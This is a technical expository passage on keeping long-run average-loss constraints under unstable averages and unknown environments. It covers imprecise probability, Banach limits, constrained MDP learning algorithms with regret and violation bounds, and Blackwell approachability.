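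A limit on swings also guarantees long quiet periods. Avigad and colleagues ask when the average will be **locally stable**, meaning it hardly moves between some turn n and a later turn K(n). If K(n) = 2n, for example, we can look at the stretches from turn 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. If in each stretch the average had more than a 10 percent chance of moving by more than 0.1, the expected number of swings would eventually exceed Bishop's bound. So in at least one stretch, the average has at least a 90 percent chance of staying within 0.1 of its value at the start of that stretch.

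For losses between 0 and 1, their formula guarantees that such a stretch starts by turn 2^4000 in any stationary world, which is far too late to be useful to an agent. The theorem also doesn't identify the stretch, and a quiet period doesn't prove that the average has settled for good.

### Finite chains and their mixing time

Much better windows exist in a **Markov chain** with finitely many states. An MDP becomes such a chain once the agent follows a fixed policy that depends only on the current state. If the chain meets the condition that Baumann and colleagues give, its probabilities approach their long-run values geometrically, so the remaining difference shrinks by at least a fixed factor each time a fixed number of turns passes.

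Suppose a good turn leads to a bad one with probability 0.02, and a bad turn leads to a good one with probability 0.08. In the long run, 0.02/(0.02 + 0.08) = 20 percent of turns are bad. If the present turn is bad, the turn t steps later is bad with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9^t. The **mixing time** is the number of turns after which the starting state no longer changes any probability by more than some small amount, often 1/4. With that threshold, the mixing time here is 12 turns.

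The differences add up to 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 8. So whatever has happened so far, the expected total loss over the next n turns is at most 0.2n + 8. This bound has the same form as cn + K, but it holds starting from any turn. In Dong and colleagues' terms, the averaging time is 8. If the expected average must be at most 0.25, a window of 160 turns is enough.

The *actual* average over 160 turns will often be higher than 0.25, because bad turns tend to cluster. In this chain, 10,000 turns are only about as informative as 530 independent ones. The average over a block of 10,000 turns has a roughly 0.2 percent chance of exceeding 0.25. As in the fair-coin world, such a block will still occur eventually, so a window of this length can make violations rare but can't rule them out.

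The window also depends on how fast the chain mixes. If both probabilities are 100 times smaller, the long-run average is still 0.2, but the 8 becomes 800 and the window for the expected average grows from 160 turns to 16,000. An agent that doesn't know how fast its world mixes could again hold a separate law for each K, but each law would now bound the expected losses from every turn on. In a finite chain that meets the condition, for any c at or above the long-run average, one of these laws is true.

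## What can be said when an average never settles?

In the world of doubling runs, the running average swings between values near 1/3 and 2/3 forever, so describing its long-run level takes a set of numbers rather than a single one. Kosoy has suggested that infra-Bayesianism does something similar for probability. Frequentists define the probability of an event as the limit of its frequency, which leaves the probability undefined when the frequency doesn't settle. Infra-Bayesianism arguably replaces the missing limit with the *convex hull* of the limit points, which is the set of those points and all mixtures of them.

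A **limit point** of a sequence is a value that the sequence keeps coming arbitrarily close to. The upper and lower limits are the highest and lowest limit points. In the doubling world, the running average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. It moves by at most 1/n at turn n, so later swings pass ever closer to each value in between. Every value from 1/3 to 2/3 is therefore a limit point.

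### The upper limit as an expectation

In *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023) built a theory on this idea, starting from work by Victor Ivanenko. They point out that no finite record can refute the assumption that frequencies converge, and that some measured frequencies keep fluctuating over very long periods.

After each turn, the frequencies of the different kinds of turn so far form a probability distribution. This sequence of distributions has at least one limit point. Each limit point gives an expected loss, and the highest of these is the upper limit of the running average.

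This highest value is an **upper expectation**. Unlike an ordinary expectation, the upper expectation of a sum can be lower than the sum of the upper expectations, though never higher. Suppose that in the doubling world one person loses 1 on every bad turn and another loses 1 on every good turn. Each person's average loss has an upper limit of 2/3, but together they lose exactly 1 per turn rather than 4/3, because their worst periods never coincide. So if each person's upper limit has a ceiling, the sum of those ceilings is a valid ceiling for their combined loss, as with token-bucket bounds.

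An upper expectation also works as a price. Suppose an insurer in the doubling world pays out 1 on every bad turn and collects a premium of 0.6 on every turn. After 524,287 turns, at the end of a bad run, it is about 35,000 behind. After 1,048,575 turns, at the end of the next good run, it is about 280,000 ahead, but each bad run leaves it with a deficit about four times as large as the last. The lowest premium that keeps these deficits from growing is 2/3, the upper expectation of the payout per turn.

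The theory can also handle new information. Suppose every second good turn is sunny, no bad turn is, and an observer counts only the turns that aren't sunny. If a share p of all turns so far is bad, the share among the turns she counts is p/(p + (1−p)/2), which swings between 1/2 and 4/5 as p swings between 1/3 and 2/3. Fröhlich and colleagues proved that counting only some turns gives the same upper expectation as applying Bayes' rule separately to each limit point, as long as the lower limit of the share of turns counted is above 0.

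*Strictly frequentist imprecise probability* (Williamson, Fröhlich and Derr, 2024), the longer version of the theory, also shows the converse, that for any upper expectation over finitely many kinds of turn, some history produces it. The frequencies in this history move around the boundary of a convex set forever. They don't need to visit the interior, because mixtures don't change the worst case. The same is true of the convex sets in infra-Bayesian laws, so taking the convex hull in Kosoy's formula doesn't change the worst case either.

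None of this gives an agent a usable law. "All limit points of the running average lie between 1/3 and 2/3" is a tail condition, so Murphy can put off complying with it for any finite number of turns. A law under which every turn is bad with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 would limit Murphy, but it is false in the doubling world, where the past determines whether the next turn is good or bad.

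### Noise with an unstable average

*Flicker noise*, a slow random fluctuation in electronic devices, gives physicists a practical reason to study averages that don't settle. *Stationary Lower Probabilities and Unstable Averages* (Kumar and Fine, 1985) explains that the noise's measured averages appear unstable, although physical considerations suggest that they stay bounded. If nothing about the source seems to change over time, one would like to model it as stationary, but in an ordinary stationary process, bounded averages settle with probability 1.

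Terrence Fine, working with Peter Walley, Anurag Kumar and others, replaced the single probability of an event with a lower and an upper probability. In one of Kumar and Fine's models, every turn is an independent coin toss, and the chance of a bad turn can vary from turn to turn. For example, each chance might lie between 0.4 and 0.6, with the running average of the chances having a lower limit of 0.4 and an upper limit of 0.6. The lower probability of an event is the lowest probability it has across all such sequences of chances.

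This model is stationary, because dropping the first turn doesn't change which sequences of chances are possible. Under each sequence, the average loss also swings between 0.4 and 0.6 with probability 1. So the event that the average never settles has lower probability 1.

Suppose instead that the average chance must settle at 0.5. Kumar and Fine show that this second model gives the same lower probability as the first to every event that finitely many turns can decide. No amount of data can therefore distinguish the two models, even though the average loss never settles in the first and always settles in the second.

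They also proved that models of this kind must have such a gap between finite and infinite events. If a stationary lower probability never exceeds some ordinary probability, and its value for an infinite event can be approximated from below using events decided by finitely many turns, then the lower probability that the average never settles is 0. Grize and Fine (1987), in *Continuous Lower Probability-Based Models for Stationary Processes*, found that a model with unstable averages can't have this continuity for all events, but built one that has it for a restricted class. Sadrolhefazi and Fine, in *Finite-Dimensional Distributions and Tail Behavior*, constructed models whose averages diverge but which almost match an ordinary stationary process on stretches of limited length.

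### Bounds from single steps

An agent can do more with constraints on single steps, because they limit in advance where the average can go. In an **imprecise Markov chain**, the agent knows only a range for each transition probability, and the probability can vary within that range from step to step.

Suppose a good turn leads to a bad one with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03, and a bad turn leads to a good one with a probability between 0.05 and 0.1. If the probabilities always take their worst values, 0.03/(0.03 + 0.05) = 37.5 percent of turns are bad in the long run. With the best values, the share is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 9 percent. *A Pointwise Ergodic Theorem for Imprecise Markov Chains* (de Cooman, De Bock and Lopatatzidis) implies that, however the probabilities vary within their ranges, all limit points of the running share of bad turns lie between these two values with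 probability 1. But the share doesn't have to settle. If the probabilities alternate between their worst and best values over stretches that keep doubling in length, it swings between about 19 and 28 percent.

The proof uses a gambler who starts with one unit of money and can never go into debt. She may take only bets whose expected gain is zero or negative under every permitted probability. De Cooman and colleagues give her a strategy that makes her wealth grow without limit on any history that breaks the bounds. The theorem requires that the starting state eventually stop mattering. This happens if, for some number n, every state has a positive upper probability of following every other in exactly n steps. *Ergodic Theorems for Lower Probabilities* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2015) proves a related theorem that isn't specific to Markov chains.

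An agent that plans for the worst can use this kind of law. If the present turn is bad, the turn t steps later is bad with probability at most 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.92^t. Summing these bounds gives an expected total loss of at most 0.375n + 7.8 over n turns, which has the form cn + K. In the world of growing runs, however, each next turn is certain to be good or certain to be bad, so a two-state chain would have to allow every probability from 0 to 1, and the bounds on the average would be 0 and 1.

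The theorem's bounds can also be looser than necessary. Suppose a bad turn is always followed by a good one, but anything may happen after a good turn. Murphy can make any particular distant turn bad, so the theorem gives a ceiling of 1 on the long-run share of bad turns. The share is actually at most 1/2, because Murphy can't make two turns in a row bad. *Limit Behaviour of Upper and Lower Expected Time Averages* (2020) notes that people often use the looser bounds because they are fairly easy to compute. *Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains* (2021) studies the expected averages directly.

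### Forcing a single number

Mathematicians can also extend the idea of a limit so that every bounded sequence has one. A **Banach limit** is a rule L that assigns a number to each bounded sequence and meets four conditions:

- L is linear, so the value of a sum is the sum of the values.
- A sequence with no negative terms has a value of at least 0.
- Dropping the first term doesn't change the value.
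- The sequence 1, 1, 1, ... has the value 1.

These conditions determine the value of some sequences. The sequences 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and 1, 0, 1, 0, ... must have the same value, because dropping the first term of one gives the other. Their sum is 1, 1, 1, ..., so each has the value 1/2.

In other cases, different Banach limits give different values. Replacing each term with the average of the n terms that start there doesn't change a sequence's Banach limit, so no Banach limit can exceed the worst average over n consecutive turns. As n grows, this worst average approaches a value that some Banach limit attains. The mathematician George Lorentz called a sequence **almost convergent** if all Banach limits give it the same value. He proved that this happens exactly when the averages over n consecutive turns approach a common value at a pace that doesn't depend on where those turns start.

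The losses in the world of growing runs fail this test because, for every n, some blocks of length n are entirely bad and others entirely good. Banach limits can assign these losses any value from 0 to 1, even though the running average settles at 1/2. Requiring every Banach limit to be at most c is equivalent to requiring that every ceiling above c can be met over some fixed window, so the original problem returns.

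One can avoid this by taking a generalized limit of the running average rather than of the losses. An **ultrafilter** of the kind needed here classifies every set of turn numbers as large or small. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large, the overlap of two large sets is large, any set that contains a large set is large, and no finite set is large. There is then exactly one number v, the generalized limit, such that for any margin, the running average is within that margin of v on a large set of turns. If the running average settles, v is its ordinary limit.

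In the doubling world, v depends on the ultrafilter. It is 2/3 if the set of turns that end bad runs (1, 7, 31, 127 and so on) is large, and 1/3 if the set of turns that end good runs (3, 15, 63 and so on) is large. There is no reason in the history to prefer one choice over the other.

Nobody can write down such an ultrafilter explicitly. To see why, suppose we pick a random set of turn numbers by tossing a fair coin for each one. Changing finitely many tosses can't change whether the set is large, so by Kolmogorov's zero-one law the probability that the set is large must be 0 or 1, if that probability exists. But the set and its complement are equally likely to be the large one, so the probability would have to be 1/2. The event therefore has no probability, whereas any event built from individual coin tosses in countably many steps does have one.

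An agent can't use a Banach limit to compute its long-run loss either. Every proof that Banach limits exist requires some form of the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them.

### Patience and time invariance

An agent that wants to treat all turns equally still has to choose some measure of long-run loss. Marinacci (1998), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance*, asked which measures follow from simple requirements on preferences. His agent has a set of possible weightings of time and judges each history by the weighting that makes it look worst. (He works with payoffs, converted here to losses.)

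*Time invariance* means that dropping any finite number of turns from the start makes no difference. Marinacci argues that any preference meant as the limit of ever weaker discounting must be time invariant. Suppose an agent satisfies a slightly stronger version of this axiom and excludes no weighting that the axioms allow. It then judges a history by the worst average over n consecutive turns, in the limit as n grows. This limit is also the highest Banach limit, so the agent considers the world of growing runs as bad as a world in which every turn is bad.

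*Complete patience* is harder to define. If the agent ignores every reordering of the turns, it can't distinguish a world where every second turn is good from one where every fourth turn is. Marinacci therefore allows only reorderings that preserve the long-run share of each level of loss, where those shares exist. This restriction, together with time invariance and a technical condition, leads to what he calls the Polya Index. To compute it, we take the average loss over the most recent part of the history, say the last 1 percent of all turns so far, and find its upper limit as the history grows. We then let the percentage shrink towards 0.

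| Measure | Growing runs | Doubling runs |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit of single losses | 1 | 1 |
| Worst average over ever longer blocks | 1 | 1 |
| Polya Index | 1/2 | 1 |
| Upper limit of the running average | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The Polya Index equals the limit of the running average whenever that limit exists. For growing runs, the last 1 percent of a long history contains many runs, so good and bad turns balance. For doubling runs, the last 1 percent often falls within a single bad run, however long the history. The agent therefore considers the doubling world to be as bad as constant misery, although half the discounted weight falls on good turns.

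The upper limit of the running average corresponds to a smaller set of weightings than the Polya Index does, so it is less pessimistic. Marinacci couldn't find an axiom that singles out this smaller set. Although the upper limit is the most common measure of long-run loss and the Polya Index is rarely used, the upper limit therefore has a less clear justification.

### Forecasts whose bias keeps returning to zero

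Knowing that a particular value is a limit point can be useful even if the average never settles there. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The program treats each probability as the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. It sets the prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

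Consider a sequence of statements that can each be proved or refuted, where the ith has price pᵢ and truth value tᵢ (1 if true, 0 if false). We give each statement a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, for example to select every tenth one. The average bias after n statements is

(w₁(p₁ − t₁) + ... + wₙ(pₙ − tₙ)) / (w₁ + ... + wₙ).

Suppose the program can efficiently generate the statements, the weights are similarly easy to compute from its prices, and the weights add up to infinity. Then 0 is a limit point of this bias, a property called **recurring unbiasedness**, so if the bias converges, it converges to 0.

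Suppose the share of true statements swings between 1/3 and 2/3, and the proofs arrive too late for traders to follow the trend. If the price were always 0.7, the bias would stay above 0.03 from some point on, and a trader who kept selling shares and limited her stakes could make unlimited profits, so the program can't keep charging 0.7. If the price is always 0.5, the bias swings between −1/6 and 1/6 and passes close to 0 on every swing, which the theorem allows. Each swing can last arbitrarily long, but if traders learn soon enough which statements are true, the bias converges to 0.

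## How does an agent learn to keep the constraint in a stable world?

If the rules of a finite MDP never change, the average loss of an agent that follows a fixed policy will settle. To keep that average below a ceiling, the agent has to find the right policy, but it starts without knowing the transition probabilities and must estimate them as it acts. Several algorithms can do this with proven limits on how much excess loss builds up while the agent learns, but most must be given a time scale in advance.

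### Does the starting state matter?

A **memoryless** policy selects actions, possibly at random, based only on the present state. Dewanto and colleagues describe the expected total loss of such a policy over n turns as approaching a straight line. Its slope is the long-run average loss, and its height at n = 0 is the **bias**, a constant that depends on the starting state.

The long-run average can also depend on the starting state. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) distinguishes four classes of MDP, each including those above it in this table.

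| Class | Requirement | Average of one memoryless policy | Best achievable average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Every memoryless policy keeps returning to every state, and not in a strict cycle | Same from every start | Same from every start |
| Unichain | Every memoryless policy ends up in a single group of recurring states | Same from every start | Same from every start |
| Weakly communicating | The agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that it leaves for good whatever it does | May depend on the start | Same from every start |
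| Multichain | None | May depend on the start | May depend on the start |

Two rooms joined by a door form a communicating MDP. If one room has loss 0 and the other has loss 1, the policy "stay where you are" has an average loss of 0 or 1, depending on where the agent starts. The best average is 0 from either room, because the agent can walk through the door. Hutter's example with the irreversible first step is multichain, since an agent that starts on the wrong side can never get an average below 1.

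### Solving for shares of time

Suppose a robot is either working or broken. While it works, it can drive fast for a reward of 1 or slowly for a reward of 0.5. Driving fast breaks it with probability 1/2. If it breaks, it spends the next turn on repairs, with a reward of 0 and a loss of 1. All other turns have a loss of 0. The ceiling on the average loss is c = 0.1.

A robot that always drives slowly has an average reward of 0.5 and no loss. One that always drives fast spends a third of its turns on repairs, so its average reward is 2/3 but its average loss is 1/3, far above the ceiling.

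The standard way to find something better, which Eitan Altman set out in the book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), is to solve for the share of time that the agent spends on each action in each state. Let f, s and b be the shares of turns that the robot spends driving fast, driving slowly and on repairs. The problem is to maximize f + 0.5s subject to

- f + s + b = 1, with no share below 0,
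- b = 0.5f, because the robot must enter repairs as often as it leaves them,
- b ≤ 0.1, the ceiling on average loss.

A larger MDP has one balance equation for each state. The objective and constraints are all linear in the shares, so the problem is a *linear programme*, which standard software solves quickly.

By the first two equations, the average reward is 0.5 + 0.25f, so the robot should drive fast as often as the ceiling allows. At the ceiling, b = 0.1, f = 0.2 and s = 0.7, and the average reward is 0.55. The robot works on 90 percent of its turns and drives fast on 20 percent of all turns, so on each working turn it should drive fast with probability 2/9. It could avoid randomness by driving fast on two out of every nine working turns, but it would have to keep count of them.

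The robot has to keep randomizing. If it chose at random once, on its first morning, between driving fast forever and driving slowly forever, it could stay within the ceiling only in expectation, like the earlier robot that tossed a coin.

### When no memoryless policy is best

In a unichain MDP, each solution of the linear programme has a memoryless policy that achieves it. Yu, Baek and Lee show with a two-state example that this can fail in a weakly communicating MDP. Stated in terms of losses, the example has a robot that is either at its dock or in the street, and on each turn it stays or moves to the other place. Staying at the dock has loss 0 and everything else has loss 1. Staying in the street earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns a reward. The ceiling is c = 0.5.

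The linear programme's solution spends half of all turns staying at the dock, half staying in the street, and none moving. But a memoryless robot that never moves stays where it started. It can get close to the ideal by moving rarely. If it leaves the dock with probability 0.01 and the street with a slightly higher probability, its average loss is 0.5 and its average reward is 0.49. If the probability of leaving the dock is 0.001, the reward is 0.499, but no memoryless policy reaches 0.5.

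A robot with a memory can bring both averages to 0.5 by staying for one turn in each place, then two, then three and so on. Moves become so rare that they stop affecting the averages. But the robot's stays eventually outlast any fixed window, so one of the best ways to keep a long-run constraint in this world breaks every fixed-window constraint with a ceiling below 1.

### Putting a price on loss

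An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't write down the linear programme. Many algorithms instead have the agent maximize its reward minus λ times its loss. They raise λ when the loss exceeds the ceiling and lower it when the loss stays below.

In the repair example, driving fast is worth 2/3 − λ/3 per turn and driving slowly is worth 0.5, so the two are equal at λ = 0.5. Suppose the robot has already learned these values and updates λ after every 30 turns by adding 0.03 × (repair turns − 3), where 3 is the number of repair turns the ceiling allows in that period. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every 30-turn period of fast driving has exactly 10 repair turns, the long-run average.

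The multiplier on the constraint starts at 0, so the robot drives fast for three periods, and the multiplier rises to 0.21, 0.42 and then 0.63. At 0.63, driving slowly is better. Each slow period lowers the multiplier by 0.09, so after two slow periods it is 0.45 and the robot speeds up again. From then on, the robot repeats a ten-period pattern with three fast periods. Its average loss settles at 0.1 and its average reward at 0.55, the same as under the best random policy.

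The price also records past violations, since here it always equals 0.03 times the total excess so far. It never rises above 0.69, so the total excess never rises above 23, and the total loss after n periods is at most 0.1n + 23. This is a bound of the form cn + K, which the agent enforces on itself. A step smaller than 0.03 makes the price steadier but K larger.

This robot keeps the constraint only because slow periods make up for fast ones. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes *soft* violation, in which good and bad periods cancel, from *hard* violation, which counts only the bad ones. It notes that hard violation can grow in proportion to time even when soft violation is zero. Over every ten periods, the robot's soft violation is 3 × 7 − 7 × 3 = 0, but its hard violation grows by 21.

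### Learning the world and the price together

Yu and colleagues combine the price with learning. Their algorithm can handle worlds with too many states for a table, as long as a known set of features describes the world. It works as follows for a planned total of T turns.

1. Divide the T turns into T^(2/3) periods of T^(1/3) turns each. A million turns become 10,000 periods of 100.
2. Before each period, estimate the value of every action at the current price by working backwards from the period's last turn. Add a bonus for actions that the data says little about, so that the agent explores them.
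3. Cap the estimates so that no state looks better than the worst state by more than a fixed amount.
4. Follow the actions with the highest estimates until the period ends.
5. Raise or lower the price according to the period's total loss, keeping it between 0 and 2/m.

Here m is a margin by which some policy can stay below the ceiling. The agent has to know m but not the policy. At the right price λ, no policy's reward plus the value of its unused allowance can exceed the best permitted policy's reward. For the policy that stays m below the ceiling, the unused allowance is worth at least λm. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so λm can't exceed 1, which limits λ to at most 1/m. In the repair example m is 0.1, so the limit is 10, although the right price is only 0.5.

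The argument assumes that a correct weight for the constraint exists. Yu and colleagues proved this for every weakly communicating MDP that has finitely many states and actions and in which some memoryless policy meets the constraint. Earlier proofs covered only narrower classes of MDPs.

### How fast the excess shrinks

Researchers judge these algorithms by two totals over T turns. The regret is how much less reward the agent gets than the best policy that keeps the constraint, and the violation is the agent's total loss minus cT. If both grow more slowly than T, the agent's average reward approaches that of the best such policy, and any excess of its average loss over c shrinks to zero.

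*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) presents the first algorithms with proven guarantees for weakly communicating MDPs with constraints. Over T steps, regret and constraint violation both grow roughly like T^(2/3). A variant reduces both to √T, but nobody knows an efficient way to do its planning step. For ergodic MDPs, the paper gives an algorithm with regret of √T and a violation that stays roughly constant. That algorithm aims slightly below the ceiling, so staying under it later can make up for exceeding it early on.

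The price-based algorithm of Yu, Baek and Lee also has a rate of T^(2/3), which improved on the previous best of T^(3/4) for an efficient algorithm in worlds described by features. Two sources of error determine the rate. Planning as if the world ended after each period of H turns adds an error of up to a fixed amount per period, or about T/H in total, which shrinks as the periods get longer. But the price changes only once per period, and the allowance for this delay grows like √(HT). Setting H = T^(1/3) balances the two, making each about T^(2/3).

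*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026), a later paper from the same group, removes the delay by replacing the price with a debt. The debt is the total excess loss so far, and the agent treats it as part of the state. On each turn, the agent's reward changes by Φ(old debt) − Φ(new debt). The penalty Φ is zero for negative debts, grows with the square of the debt until the debt reaches √T, and then grows linearly with slope 2/m.

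The slope of Φ sets the penalty for each additional unit of debt. With T equal to a million and m = 0.1, the slope is 0 when the agent has savings, 0.5 at a debt of 25, and 20 at any debt of 1,000 or more. If Φ kept growing with the square of the debt, the penalty for a single turn could become large enough to invalidate the bounds. Over the agent's life, the changes in Φ add up to a single penalty for the final debt. The rule for rewards never changes, and the agent can calculate how its debt will develop, so it has nothing extra to learn.

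| Algorithm | World | Regret | Violation | Average excess after a million turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Ergodic | √T | constant | about 0.000001 |
| Chen and colleagues, efficient version | Weakly communicating | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | about 0.01 |
| Yu and colleagues, price | Weakly communicating, with features | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | about 0.01 |
| Yu and colleagues, debt | Weakly communicating, with a table of states | √T | √T | about 0.001 |

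The last column leaves out logarithms and constants that depend on the world. Those constants can be large. Apart from logarithms, no algorithm can improve on √T for regret and violation together. The debt-based algorithm is the first to achieve this rate in polynomial time for weakly communicating MDPs. The number of operations still grows like T^(5/2), which is 10^15 for a million turns, before multiplying by the number of actions and the square of the number of states.

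Yu and colleagues tested it on a chain of eight states with two actions, in ten runs of 32,000 turns. Regret and violation both grew more slowly than the number of turns. Chen and colleagues' efficient algorithm had negative regret: it earned more than the best permitted policy, but did so by breaking the constraint at a steady rate. Its linear programme allows a small excess in every period, and the periods were only seven turns long.

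### What the agent has to be told

In that experiment, the researchers calculated the margin m and two other quantities from the true model of the world, which a real agent wouldn't have, and gave them to the debt-based algorithm.

The two further quantities are the **spans** of the loss and the reward under the best policy, which the algorithm needs to judge how far to trust differences between its estimates. The span of a policy's loss is the difference between its highest and lowest bias, or how much the starting state can change the total loss over a long life. Under the best policy in the repair example, a robot that starts out broken has a total loss 0.9 higher than one that starts out working, so the span is 0.9.

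| Algorithm | Time scale it needs as input, besides T |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, ergodic | Mixing time, and the longest average time between visits to any state |
| Chen and colleagues, efficient version | Span of the loss |
| Yu and colleagues, price | Spans of loss and reward |
| Yu and colleagues, debt | Spans of loss and reward |

If the agent doesn't know T, it can guess a value and start again with twice that value whenever the guessed time runs out. The totals then grow at the same rates, up to logarithmic factors. Not knowing the spans is a harder problem. In an MDP without a constraint, the best policy's span is at most the diameter, and the UCRL2 algorithm doesn't need to know the diameter, though its regret depends on it. Chen and colleagues point out that the argument for this bound on the span fails once there is a constraint, and they trace apparent errors in two earlier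 analyses to this difficulty.

The robot at the dock shows how badly it can fail. The robot can always get to the other place in one turn, so the diameter is 1. But the span of its loss is 49 if it leaves the dock with probability 0.01, and 499 if it leaves with probability 0.001. The span grows without limit as the policy approaches the best reward. The algorithms for weakly communicating MDPs exclude this case by assuming that some memoryless policy is optimal and has the same averages from every start. Chen and colleagues took this assumption from a textbook theorem, but the example shows that it isn't always true under a constraint.

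*Feasible Q-Learning for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Blanchet and colleagues, 2024) gives a method that needs no such input, but only for an agent without a constraint. The agent estimates the discounted value of each action in each state and raises γ as it learns. In each round, a simulator supplies one sample of the next state for every action in every state. The agent then moves each estimate towards (1−γ) times the immediate reward plus γ times the best estimate in the sampled next state.

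They set γ to 1 − t^(−1/5) in round t to estimate the best achievable average. The horizon is then the fifth root of t, so it reaches 10 turns after 100,000 rounds and 100 turns after ten billion. Dong and colleagues chose the same growth rate. Raising γ faster would make the estimates too noisy. After T rounds, the error in the estimated average is at most about the mixing time divided by T^(1/5). They use a different schedule to find a good policy, and the bound for that is the mixing time divided by T^(1/8).

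The guarantee is far weaker when the algorithm isn't given the mixing time. For a mixing time of 12 turns and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound for finding a good policy is about 120^8 rounds, or 4 × 10^16, ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier algorithm that is given the mixing time needs about 12,000 samples for each action in each state. Jin and colleagues say their bounds leave "tremendous room for improvement", and in preliminary simulations the method did well without any information about the mixing time.

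### Deep networks

These guarantees don't fully carry over to agents that use deep networks. According to Yu and colleagues, the results for general kinds of policy cover only ergodic and unichain worlds. Satheesh and Aggarwal (2026) achieved the best rate among them, √T, but their bound also includes an error from the network's imperfect fit that can grow in proportion to T.

Researchers also have to choose which average to constrain. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) describes a limit on long-run average loss and a limit on discounted loss. The two averages can differ widely. Suppose a working machine breaks with probability 0.001 per turn, a broken one recovers with the same probability, and each broken turn counts as a loss of 1. The machine is broken half the time in the long run, but if it starts out working, its discounted average loss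 for γ = 0.99 is only 0.083. *ACPO* (2023) presents a learning method for constraints on the long-run average.

Kazemi and colleagues note two problems with raising γ: most algorithms for discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1, and how high γ has to be depends on the world, which the agent doesn't know.

In a well-known test of adjustable penalties with deep networks, the constraint applied to an average over a fixed period. For *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained simulated robots to reach goals, press buttons and push boxes without touching hazards. The policy networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the simpler robots trained for 10 million turns. Each unsafe turn counted as 1, and the ceiling was an expected total of 25 per episode of 1,000 turns, or 0.025 per turn. Agents with an adjustable penalty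 for unsafe turns kept to the ceiling fairly reliably but earned less reward than unconstrained agents. Constrained policy optimization, which tries to keep every update within the constraint, exceeded the ceiling in nearly all the tasks.

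## How can the constraint be kept when the world changes arbitrarily?

The learning algorithms for MDPs assume that transition probabilities never change. Other methods assume nothing about the sequence of events, so an opponent may choose each event after seeing everything the agent has done. But these methods require that an action affect only the current turn's losses, so their guarantees don't apply directly to a game like the Big Match, where one move can fix the loss on every later turn.

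With a single kind of loss, the agent needs an action (possibly a randomized one) whose expected loss is at most c whatever the opponent does. If such an action exists, the agent can repeat it forever. Otherwise, the opponent can keep the expected loss above c on every turn. With several kinds of loss, an action that is safe for one may be bad for another, so the agent has to balance the losses over time.

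### Steering an average into a target

Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors each turn. A thief can cause a loss of up to 1 at the unwatched door and none at the other. The guard wants the average loss at each door to be at most 1/2. No choice guarantees this on a single turn, because the loss at the unwatched door may be 1. But the guard can achieve it in the long run by always watching the door that has lost more so far. The higher total then doesn't grow that turn, and the lower one can overtake it by at most 1, so the totals never differ by more than 1. Since the two doors together lose at most 1 per turn, neither total exceeds n/2 + 1/2 after n turns.

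David Blackwell found the general rule in 1956. Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026), in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*, restate it for games in which each turn produces a list of numbers, such as the losses at the two doors. A target set is **approachable** if the agent can make the running average of these lists approach it, whatever the opponent does. For a closed convex target, this is possible exactly when the following condition holds:

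*For every way of weighting the numbers, the agent has an action whose weighted total, whatever the opponent does, is no higher than the highest weighted total in the target.*

In the guard's game, let the weights be u for the first door and v for the second. The highest weighted total in the target is (u + v)/2. If the guard watches the door with the larger weight, the thief can cause a weighted total of at most the smaller of u and v, which is never more than their average. Negative weights need no check, because the target has no lower limit. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) gives an equivalent condition for games where both players can randomize. The condition is that if the agent knew the opponent's choice in advance, it would always have a reply that lands in the target.

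Blackwell's algorithm finds the point of the target nearest to the running average and uses the differences between the average and that point as weights. If the doors have average losses of 0.6 and 0.4, the nearest point is (0.5, 0.4), so all the weight falls on the first door and the guard watches it. If the average is already in the target, the guard can take any action.

After T turns, the distance from the target is at most 2L/√T, where L is the greatest possible length of one turn's list, treated as a vector. The total excess is the gap between the average and the target, multiplied by T. The algorithm chooses weights so that the next turn never pushes this excess further in the direction it already points. At worst the push is at right angles to the excess, so by Pythagoras' theorem the square of the excess grows by at most a fixed amount per turn. The excess therefore grows no faster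 than √T, and dividing it by T gives a distance that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

The bound holds at every T, and the algorithm doesn't take the length of the game as an input. For the guard, the bound gives a distance of at most 0.02 after 10,000 turns. The actual excess is at most 0.00005.

### The best choice in hindsight

Agents usually want to earn reward while keeping the constraint. A natural goal is to earn as much as the best fixed mix of actions that would have kept the constraint, chosen in hindsight. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that this is impossible in general. We can restate their counterexample as a story about a driver who chooses a speed each turn before knowing whether the road is icy. The driver's average loss must be at most 0.5 in the long run.

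| | Dry road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | reward 1, loss 0 | reward 1, loss 1 |
| Drive slowly | reward 0, loss 0 | reward −1, loss 0 |

Suppose the road is icy for 1,000 turns and then dry for 1,000. In hindsight, the agent should have driven fast throughout, for an average reward of 1 and an average loss of exactly 0.5. But during the ice it couldn't know that dry roads would follow. To be within the ceiling at turn 1,000, it had to drive slowly on half of the icy turns, which left it with an average reward of 0. Even if it then drove fast on every dry turn, its final average reward would be only 0.5.

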